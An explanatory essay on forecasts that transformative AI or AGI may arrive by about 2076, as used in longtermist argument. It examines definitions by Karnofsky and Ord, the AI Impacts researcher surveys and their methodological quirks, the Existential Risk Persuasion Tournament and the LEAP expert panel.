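# Transformative AI and other world-altering events expected within decades: the forecasts and the evidence for them

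## The claim, its terms and its place in longtermist argument

Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. The Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined the word around 2017. Its defenders usually argue that future people matter as much as people alive today, that there may be very many of them, and that present actions can affect how their lives go. The last premise is the easiest to attack, since nobody can trace the effects of an ordinary action over centuries. Longtermists have answered by looking for events that people can influence now and whose results would last a very long time, of which human extinction is the clearest example.

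Many longtermists also believe that another transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution may well happen within about fifty years, by about 2076, and that it would greatly improve the human condition if it goes well. Their leading candidate is advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

### What counts as transformative AI

The usual term for AI of this importance comes from Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave two definitions. On the first, which he offered as a rough sketch, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The second sets three tests, and AI that passes any one of them counts:

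- It could do all the necessary work of human scientists, unaided, in developing some other technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of full-time jobs worldwide or more than half of world wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

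Neither definition strictly implies the other, though Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the second would quite likely meet the first. The first definition describes an effect on the world, while the second definition's tests about science and jobs describe what AI systems could do, whether or not anyone uses them that way. Karnofsky's forecast uses the second definition.

His colleague Luke Muehlhauser found that most people who encountered the first definition imagined too small a change, perhaps because they had heard talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, he tried to correct this by charting six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

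Forecasters also use several related terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though each forecaster sets the exact test. High-level machine intelligence, a term from surveys of AI researchers, has changed meaning. In an early survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, it meant a system that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Katja Grace and her colleagues later used it to mean unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is harder to achieve. Full automation of labour, also a survey term, is the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

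Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be mostly a less demanding standard than AGI or high-level machine intelligence, because a system that excelled in only a few fields, such as scientific research, might still transform the world. Ord now uses the term more demandingly. In *Broad Timelines*, his March 2026 essay for Forethought, it means AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He told Rob Wiblin in a July 2026 interview that this lies "somewhere towards superintelligence", meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. Transformative AI could therefore come before AGI on Karnofsky's definition but would probably come after it on Ord's, so their dates are not directly comparable.

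Ord disagrees with commentators who conclude that terms this loose are useless. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers at the bottom can sensibly plan for poor visibility, even though they won't be able to say at which step they entered the cloud. The concept becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, and Ord thinks this has already happened, since people can reasonably dispute whether current systems qualify. The vagueness adds at most a few years of uncertainty to a forecast that extends to 2076, but it may determine whether a forecast of 2028 was right.

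### Karnofsky's estimates and his other candidates

In May 2016 Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. He considered that figure moderately robust, and he was highly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce a figure of at least 1%. He gave only modest weight to trends in computing power and to surveys of researchers, whose answers he thought were largely off the cuff. He relied mainly on long discussions with three technical advisers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were making a list of the kinds of reasoning that AI researchers had not yet reproduced. The list did not look especially long to him, and no item on it clearly required decades of trial and error.

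Karnofsky acknowledged that this evidence was weak. His advisers were close friends, early in their careers and not a representative sample of the field (Amodei now runs the AI company Anthropic). The conversations were not recorded, so he did not expect outsiders to find the case convincing. The 10% estimate is the considered judgement of someone who had spent a year on the question, but outside readers can check very little of what went into it.

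Five years later, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. A straight line between the last two figures gives roughly 57% by 2076. By then he had narrowed his target to AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology, which is close to the first test in his 2016 list.

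Karnofsky also asked in 2016 whether any other development might match AI, and named seven:

- biology advanced enough to understand and modify the human body or brain far better than today
- extremely cheap, clean and scalable energy
- radically better manufacturing, possibly with atomic precision
- social science good enough to design institutions that change how people think and live
- global catastrophes, particularly pandemics and worst-case climate change
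- dramatic shifts in relations between states
- dramatic shifts in cultural values

He ranked AI first for several reasons. Most of the other developments did not seem to him much more likely than transformative AI over the following twenty years. Pandemics were the main exception, and shifts in geopolitics or values could also be exceptions if "dramatic" was defined mildly enough. AI research was moving fast, and there was a serious hypothesis about how it could lead to transformative AI, perhaps with one to three further breakthroughs as general as deep learning, the method behind most recent progress. Nobody he consulted could name a clear obstacle. By contrast, growing meat from stem cells faced several known hard steps, some of which would clearly involve long delays for experiments and regulation. He gave it no more than a 5% chance of competing with ordinary meat within twenty years.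 He also argued that unexpectedly fast progress in AI could bring about almost any of the other developments, and that AI was especially in need of philanthropic money.

The comparison was uneven because Karnofsky had studied AI closely but, as he conceded, had not investigated many of the other possibilities to his satisfaction. The list also mixes things that could make life much better with things that could only make it worse. A pandemic, for example, may have effects as large as an industrial revolution's, but it makes no sense to hope that a pandemic will "go well".

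### Which forecasts the main authors rely on

Three works did much to spread the claim, and they took their dates from different sources. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) starts from expert opinion. An extract published in Nautilus, *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), cites a 2016 survey in which AI researchers on average gave a 50% chance by 2061 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Ord infers that AGI is more likely than not within a century and starts his discussion of AI risk from that estimate. He also says that expecting AGI within fifty years is far from a fringe view.

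MacAskill's main concern in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) is value lock-in, in which one set of values becomes entrenched more or less permanently. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* reproduces the central passage, in which he argues that AGI systems could copy themselves and would not age, so a ruling ideology that controlled them could in principle last as long as civilisation. MacAskill also uses growth theory to argue that AGI would speed up the economy. In the book's *End Notes*, he cites the economists William Nordhaus and Philippe Aghion and recommends a report by Tom Davidson on how AI could set off a growth explosion. He notes that the result depends on how easily AI can substitute for other inputs and on whether new ideas are getting harder to find. This literature concerns the size of the event and contains little about its timing.

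Karnofsky set out his own case in *The Most Important Century*, a series of posts on his blog, Cold Takes. He says his dates rest mainly on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra's model for estimating how much computation it would take to train a transformative system. He used the length of time people have been trying to build such AI, and the very long-run history of economic growth, only to decide how sceptical to be at the outset. He discloses that the reports behind this evidence came from Open Philanthropy, where he was then co-chief executive. The three authors do not all repeat the same forecast, but their sources overlap, since MacAskill and Karnofsky both use Davidson's growth report.

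Two of the three advocates have since moved to dates much earlier than the claim's limit of fifty years. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that in his work he now takes seriously the prospect of human-level AI within the next few years. Ord wrote in 2020 that those who urged caution expected AGI in decades, not years, but his 2026 median for transformative AI is 2038.

### What a forecast gives a date for

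Forecasts that sound alike may date three different things: when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when society has changed as a result. Surveys about high-level machine intelligence date a capability, because their questions are about what machines could do. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate mostly does the same. Ord's forecast dates a change in society, since his definition requires progress to be already running at double speed. Some of the milestones that two researchers discuss in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* are also changes in society, such as sustained economic growth of 5% a year or more. Although the two researchers work for the same institute, their dates for key milestones differ by factors of two or three.

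The gaps between the three could be long. Ord suggested to Wiblin that a new superintelligent system might resemble an exceptionally gifted new graduate. It would be the best applicant for any entry-level job but would lack the experience and relationships needed to run a large company. He guessed that reaching senior performance might take from six months to twenty years, depending on the job. With a twenty-year lag, a system that appeared in 2060 would not be doing senior work until 2080, after the fifty years are over.

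Muehlhauser explains in a footnote that Open Philanthropy meant that impact on the scale of the industrial revolution might be more or less "locked in" by the date it named, not necessarily that it would have been felt by then. On that reading, a forecast could come true before any economic statistic changed, and it would be very hard to score.

Most forecasters summarise their view with a median date, the year by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened. In 2021, Karnofsky's median for transformative AI was 2060, and his forecast implied about a one in three chance that it would come after 2100 or never.

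Karnofsky also made two conditional forecasts. He gave at least a 50% chance that, if transformative AI arrives, humans as we know them would soon stop being the main force in world events. He also gave at least a 50% chance that, if that happened too, whatever replaced them could create a stable civilisation across the galaxy. Multiplying his two-thirds probability of transformative AI this century by 50% for each later step gives about 17% for all three. Quoting the final 50% without its conditions would overstate the overall probability threefold.

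A median also doesn't show how spread out a forecast is. Ord's 80% interval, which leaves a tenth of the probability on each side, runs from three years to a hundred, so Forethought implies a probability between 50% and 90% by 2076. The median can also differ from the most likely year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for expecting advanced AI soon, has a distribution that peaks in 2028 but a median of 2030. He gives only a 27% chance that AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist by 2028.

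### Four premises

The argument that such an event deserves priority now needs four premises, and evidence can bear on each of them:

1. The event arrives by about 2076.
2. It is large, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.
3. It can go well, and leave people much better off.
4. What people do now affects whether it goes well.

Nearly all the forecasts bear on the first premise. "May well happen" is a modest standard. Karnofsky thought a 10% chance over twenty years was enough to help make AI a major priority for his organisation, so evidence that the event will probably not happen by 2076 would not refute him. But he rejected arguments that treat a chance as worth acting on just because nobody can prove it is tiny.

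The first premise, about the date, and the second, about size, must use the same definition of the event, because a forecaster can bring the date forward by choosing a smaller event. People also disagree about size for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) divides the debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics", and attributes their disagreement mainly to different views of how technology has changed in the past and will change in future. If this is right, better measurements of AI systems will not settle the second premise, and evidence from economic history will matter more.

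The same study points out that whether AGI would transform society at all is a question that comes before whether it would help or harm. Not all advocates of the claim expect AGI to help. Karnofsky writes in Cold Takes that it is very unclear whether the transition would be good or bad, and says only that it could go many ways and that people have a chance to affect which. The third premise likewise requires only that a good outcome be possible and leaves open how likely it is.

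The fourth premise turns a forecast into a reason to act. MacAskill supports it with history, arguing that the abolition of slavery depended on a campaign that might never have happened. B. V. E. Hyde has objected that longtermists exaggerate how far individuals can steer events, because economic, technological and institutional forces often produce the same outcome whatever anyone attempts. If that holds for AI, longtermists would have no particular reason to work on the event, even if it were near, large and beneficial.

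## Surveys of AI researchers

Since at least the 1970s, researchers have surveyed experts about when they expect advanced AI. Ord took his starting date in *The Precipice* from a recent survey. Answers to these surveys bear mainly on the first premise, that the event arrives by about 2076, although respondents also judged whether the results would be good or bad.

### Müller and Bostrom's survey

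In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported the results of a survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents for the years by which there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median estimates were about 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. These estimates strongly support the fifty-year claim, though later surveys used a harder test.

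Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people from two sets of conferences, a Greek AI association and a list of the hundred most-cited authors in the field, and 170 (31%) replied. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts, all from the most-cited list. The largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI, whereas most AI researchers at the time worked on narrow tasks such as playing Go or reading mammograms. People who choose to work on AGI presumably think it is achievable. The bias was moderate, since the median date was 2040 for the AGI group and 2050 for the most-cited authors.

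In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, asked 193 Fellows of the field's main scientific society when superintelligence would arrive, and 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, two thirds chose "more than 25 years" and a quarter chose "never". Etzioni presented these results as a rebuttal of Bostrom. But "more than 25 years" covers any date after 2041, so the survey doesn't show whether the respondents who chose it expected superintelligence before 2076.

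### The AI Impacts series

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. For the first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and her colleagues invited everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS and ICML, in 2015. They used the stricter test for high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task and not just most professions. They asked respondents to ignore tasks in which being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

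AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Almost all the questions stayed the same, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the forecast dates are easier to compare with one another than with Müller and Bostrom's. The main change was the sample, which grew from two conferences to six publication venues in 2023.

| Survey | People invited | Replies | Median date, high-level machine intelligence | Median date, full automation of labour |
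|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 549 in four groups | 170 (31%) | 2040–2050 (easier test) | not asked |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 1,634 authors, two venues | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | about 4,270 authors, two venues | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | about 18,500 authors, six venues | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 | 19,874 addresses, six venues | 2,052 (10%), of which 1,580 analysed | 2042 | 2098 |

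AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It calls this the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is puzzling because its own 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. The analysts discarded 472 replies, mostly or entirely from people they had invited by mistake. The results were more than 18 months old when they came out, so they don't reflect anything AI systems did in 2025 or 2026. The 2024 figures in the table come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

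The median date for high-level machine intelligence barely changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 2023 survey, little more than a year later, put it 13 years earlier, and the next survey put it another five years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and many respondents probably revised their views after using it and similar systems. Recruiting respondents from more publication venues may also have contributed.

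Some of the change between surveys is due to chance. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a late 2019 survey by a separate team, in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every or almost every task by 2060. The team also resurveyed some people who had answered the 2016 survey. Their combined date for a 50% chance had moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the change to be statistically significant. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had much larger samples, so chance is unlikely to explain all of the 13-year difference between their results.

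A more recent poll is too small to extend the series. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in the first nine days of October 2026. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 19.4% expected it in three to five. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. That standard is much easier to meet than doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Just over half of the respondents thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, so many of those who expect AGI soon may also expect that breakthrough soon.

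### From individual answers to one date

The AI Impacts median is not the middle answer in a list of dates. Each respondent supplies three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The analysts then find the curve from a standard family, the gamma distributions, that passes closest to those points. This gives every respondent *i* a full forecast *F<sub>i</sub>(t)*, the probability that the event has happened by year *t*. The combined forecast is the plain average of these curves:

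*F(t) = [F<sub>1</sub>(t) + F<sub>2</sub>(t) + … + F<sub>n</sub>(t)] / n*

The median date is the year in which *F(t)* reaches 50%. Suppose that half the respondents gave a 90% chance by 2050 and the other half gave 10%. The average would be 50%, so the published median would be 2050, although no respondent gave a 50% chance by that year. Averaging keeps the disagreement between researchers in the final curve, which makes the curve very wide. The 2023 forecast for high-level machine intelligence reached 10% by 2027 but did not reach 50% until 2047.

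Fitting gamma curves also forces every forecast to rise to 100% eventually, even if the respondent thinks the event may never happen. If someone gives low probabilities for every year in the question, the shape of the curve determines when their forecast reaches 50%. This matters most for late dates such as 2116, which depend heavily on extrapolation. Tom Adamczewski has reanalysed the 2023 answers and released code that anyone can use to try other methods (*Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*).

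### Every task and every occupation

In 2023 AI Impacts asked some survey participants when machines would be able to do every task (high-level machine intelligence) and others when machines would be able to do every occupation (full automation of labour), according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the main paper on the survey, gives a median of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for full automation of labour.

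Full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that outperform people at every task should outperform them in every occupation too. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent was necessarily inconsistent. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and large random groups of researchers should hold much the same views. Nearly all of the 69-year gap must therefore come from how the questions were asked.

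Grace and her colleagues do not know why the gap is so large, and Portfolio reports the same uncertainty about the 2024 results. They point to some differences between the two sets of questions. Only people asked about high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Omitting this assumption could make the other date later, but it could account for 69 years only if respondents thought such a disruption very likely. How tasks relate to occupations is also debatable, since someone may think that a job involves more than the tasks that make it up.

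The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, those asked about it gave dates for particular jobs, including truck driver, surgeon and AI researcher, and for a job they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that "every task" does not bring to mind, in which case their later date is the more considered one. It may equally have made them think of licensing rules and customers who prefer a human, which they had been instructed to disregard, in which case their date is too late. The survey does not show which happened.

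So neither date deserves much weight as a prediction of timing. Changing the wording of the question moves the median by 69 years, while eight years of progress in AI, from 2016 to 2024, made the median for high-level machine intelligence 19 years earlier. The gap between the two wordings has also varied, from 77 years in 2016 to 104 in 2022 and 56 in 2024.

The wording also determines whether the median forecast falls before or after 2076. The 2023 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a better than even chance by that year. They gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, and a straight line between those points implies about 30% by 2076. The same calculation on the 2016 figures gives about 26%. Even the full-automation forecasts therefore support saying that such AI may well exist within fifty years, though not that it probably will.

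Both figures measure something slightly different from the probability of transformative AI. Karnofsky's test is easier to meet, which should make transformative AI as he defines it more likely by any given year, but society could change well after AI reaches the capability that respondents were asked to forecast. The forecast for high-level machine intelligence also assumes that science continues undisturbed. If respondents took that assumption seriously, the probability without it must be somewhat lower.

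### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varies the form of the question. Some respondents give the years by which they think the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. Others give the probability that it will happen by each of several fixed years. A respondent with a settled forecast would describe the same probability distribution either way.

Researchers give later forecasts when asked for the probability of an event within a given number of years than when asked for the year it reaches a given probability. When AI Impacts asked in 2016 for the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, the median answer was 40 years away. When it asked other respondents for the probability within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. Later surveys used both forms and pooled the answers, so each published date falls between the dates the two forms would give separately.

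Müller and Bostrom asked only for the year by which an event would reach a given probability. Their dates would probably have been later if they had asked for the probability of the event by a given year. The difference matters for the longtermist claim because "within about fifty years" sets a year and leaves the probability open. That is closer to the fixed-year questions, to which respondents give lower probabilities.

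### Who replies

The response rate in the AI Impacts series has fallen from 21% to 10%. If people who ignore the invitation think differently from those who respond, a larger sample will not remove the error. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that many researchers are unconcerned about the risks of AI, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently. This argument applies most directly to the questions about extinction, but the forecast dates could also be affected, since people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to spend time on a survey about it.

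Suppose the tenth of invited researchers who replied gave an average probability of 50% for some date. The average among everyone invited could then be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on the views of the other nine tenths. Neither extreme is plausible, but the published figure represents AI researchers only if those who didn't reply hold roughly similar views.

To limit response bias, Grace and her colleagues told invited researchers little about the survey's contents before they agreed to take part, and in 2023 they found that most groups responded at similar rates. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method, and she partly blames her own terse account of the 2022 survey. The checks on response rates are reassuring about traits that an outsider can look up, such as where someone works, but they cannot show whether people who expect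 AI soon were more likely to reply.

Survey results can depend heavily on who takes part. In 2016, respondents from Asia gave a median of 30 years until high-level machine intelligence, while those from North America gave 74. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey, because those companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. If these researchers expect advanced AI sooner than academics do, as their leaders' public statements suggest, their under-representation makes the median later.

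### Are the answers too casual to count?

Karnofsky gave surveys little weight in 2016 because he thought most respondents answered off the cuff. The later results largely support him. Respondents gave lower probabilities when a question named a year, and their dates moved by decades when it mentioned occupations, which should not happen if they had already worked out a forecast. People who are expert at building AI systems also may not be skilled at predicting how the whole field will develop over half a century.

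thezvi's *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, raises a further problem. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave only about a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within two years of high-level machine intelligence. Mowshowitz finds this senseless, since machines that already beat people at everything, with a very different design, would hardly beat them by a small margin. This is weaker evidence of carelessness than the gap between tasks and occupations, because "vastly" has no agreed meaning and a machine could be slightly better at some professions while far ahead in others.

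A large sample reduces only some of the error in a survey. Guesses that are too early tend to cancel out guesses that are too late, but errors that a question induces in everyone remain, however many people answer. The effects of question wording show that these shared errors amount to decades.

Still, the surveys are easier to check than Karnofsky's preferred evidence, which was unrecorded conversations with three friends. AI Impacts publishes its questions and has released anonymised answers, so critics can find and measure the inconsistencies. Its respondents also come from across the research field and qualify by publishing papers, whatever they think about the future of AI. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the researchers who reply commonly see a substantial chance of very advanced AI by 2076, which matters to longtermists, but they are poor evidence for choosing between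 a probability of 30% and one of 60%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* draws on a panel of AI scientists, economists and forecasters chosen for their past accuracy, who answer questions every month. Asking people repeatedly and including forecasters with strong records might produce more careful answers.

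## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and public platforms

AI researchers know their field, but few of them have a record as forecasters. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues scored people's predictions about world events and identified superforecasters, whose short-range forecasts are unusually accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, has since asked superforecasters and specialists the same questions about the rest of the century.

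### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* presents the results of a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, biological threats, climate change, nuclear war or existential risk in general. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, described questions about the next three years, the next ten, and thirty years or more ahead.

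The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then combined these into mixed teams. In the last stage, each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout, and each team wrote a summary of the main arguments on both sides.

The organisers paid for accuracy on questions that would resolve within a few years. For distant questions, they asked participants to predict each other's answers and rewarded those who came closest. They also offered prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Paying people to predict each other's answers lets the organisers pay out within months. But it rewards knowledge of what the group believes, so if the whole group shares a mistake, those who reproduce it will win.

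For the main questions, a catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of the world's population died within five years. Extinction included any fall in population to below 5,000. The median forecasts come from the tournament's full report, *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023).

| Cause, by 2100 | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: domain experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: domain experts |
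|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters in every row, and the gap was wider for extinction than for catastrophe. The experts' estimate was twice as high for nuclear catastrophe and a hundred times as high for extinction from an engineered pathogen. Both groups thought AI was the most likely of the listed causes of extinction. The rows do not add up to the totals, partly because the table leaves out some causes and partly because medians do not add.

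Participants in the tournament also gave the probability that Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had helped to run the 2012–13 survey, would say by a given year that AGI existed. The median superforecaster put this at about 20% by 2050 and 75% by 2100, and a straight line between the two gives just under 50% by 2076. Yet superforecasters gave only about a 3% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2100. They evidently did not expect AGI to transform the economy nearly as fast as some growth models allow. These forecasts closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they are out of date on timing.

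### Why months of discussion changed so little

In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten writes that the organisers hoped the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead the two groups to converge on good estimates. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

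This would be odd if both groups were weighing evidence impartially, since each should have treated the other's opinion as evidence. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants were looking for support for what they already believed, which is easier when their forecasts won't be tested soon. They point out that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones. That pattern fits this explanation, but it also fits the view, held by most people worried about AI, that AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable.

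Participants also blamed their disagreement on gaps in one another's knowledge. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI risk seriously, wrote afterwards that many fellow superforecasters dismissed recent progress in AI as another round of hype, and that he could not get them to look at it closely. He had also met few experts who knew much about machine learning. Sceptics could reply that people who choose a career in preventing extinction were worried before they started, so their pessimism is a poor guide to the evidence. Sceptics also pointed to the poor record of confident predictions of doom.

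Results so far have not settled whether superforecasters or experts forecast better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did so by more.

The Forecasting Research Institute then tested some of these explanations in a smaller study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The "concerned" group, all domain experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The groups read and discussed each other's arguments at length, and again neither moved much. The researchers found moderate evidence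 against the idea that participants had failed to engage or had misunderstood one another.

The groups were much closer when asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms. Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Much of the dispute about 2100 therefore seems to be about how fast change will come and how hard it is to kill everyone. Many sceptics assumed that the world changes slowly and that humans adapt. The concerned participants thought that creating something more intelligent than people was dangerous unless shown otherwise. Facts about current AI systems do little to settle which side has the burden of proof.

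This disagreement matters less to the longtermist claim's first premise, the date, than to its third, that the event can go well. The median superforecaster, for example, expected AGI this century but thought extinction very unlikely.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it announced in *Introducing LEAP* as a three-year study. The first wave of questions went out in the summer of 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers. The Institute also questions 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

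Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in experts' forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and the other half to disagreement between experts. A LEAP median is therefore the midpoint of a wide range of opinion, not a consensus. Most of the forecasts implied much slower progress than leaders of AI companies had suggested when they described superintelligence as imminent.

In the eighth wave, which ran in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AGI. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

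- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

A footnote in the Institute's summary gives a different test, under which AI must beat top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th percentile, though "vast majority" is looser than "every occupation". Both tests are easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence, the test in the AI Impacts surveys, in that they exclude physical work and allow a system that costs more than a person.

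The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree that AGI existed. Panellists then gave dates on the assumption that this would happen, and the median expert's middle date was 2050. To get a probability without the assumption, multiply the two:

*P(AGI by 2050) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4*

The same calculation works for the other dates the Institute published. The row for 2076 is based on an assumed straight line between the last two published points.

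| By | If AGI arrives before 2100 | Without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2076 | about 83% | about 66% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' unconditional probability of AGI reaches 50% in about 2057. Quoting 2050 as their median date omits the condition and puts the date seven years too early. Superforecasters also gave 80%, but with a conditional median of 2047, so their unconditional probability reaches about 40% in 2047, three years before the experts' does.

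These figures are approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose three experts put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and the probability that it arrives by 2050, if it comes at all, at 90%, 30% and 50% respectively. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each expert's own answers gives 45%, 24% and 47.5%, with a median of 45%. The Institute could remove this error by multiplying each person's answers before taking the median.

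The panel's vote creates another difficulty, since a majority might not accept that AGI exists until years after it first appears, or might never agree because the definition is so strict. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal showed a problem with this kind of question in an earlier wave. The Institute had asked what share of panellists would choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI progress by 2030, and reported the answers as the probabilities of those scenarios. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for rapid progress. Titotal also thought many respondents had misread the question. The Institute corrected its wording but maintained that its main findings stood. Titotal recommends asking directly for the probability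 of the event and adding separate questions that can be scored.

LEAP has also asked how large the effects of AI will be. In the eighth wave, panellists placed AI in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 24% chance of level 9 and 11% of level 10. Together, these give a 35% chance of an impact at least as great as agriculture's, roughly Karnofsky's first definition of transformative AI. Superforecasters gave about 32% for the two levels combined. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average expected level rose by 0.2 for experts and 0.4 for superforecasters.

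The 35% chance by 2040 seems hard to reconcile with a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. However, one figure is a mean, which a few very confident panellists can pull upwards, and the other comes from medians. Some panellists may also expect AI to match agriculture's importance without meeting the Institute's strict test for AGI.

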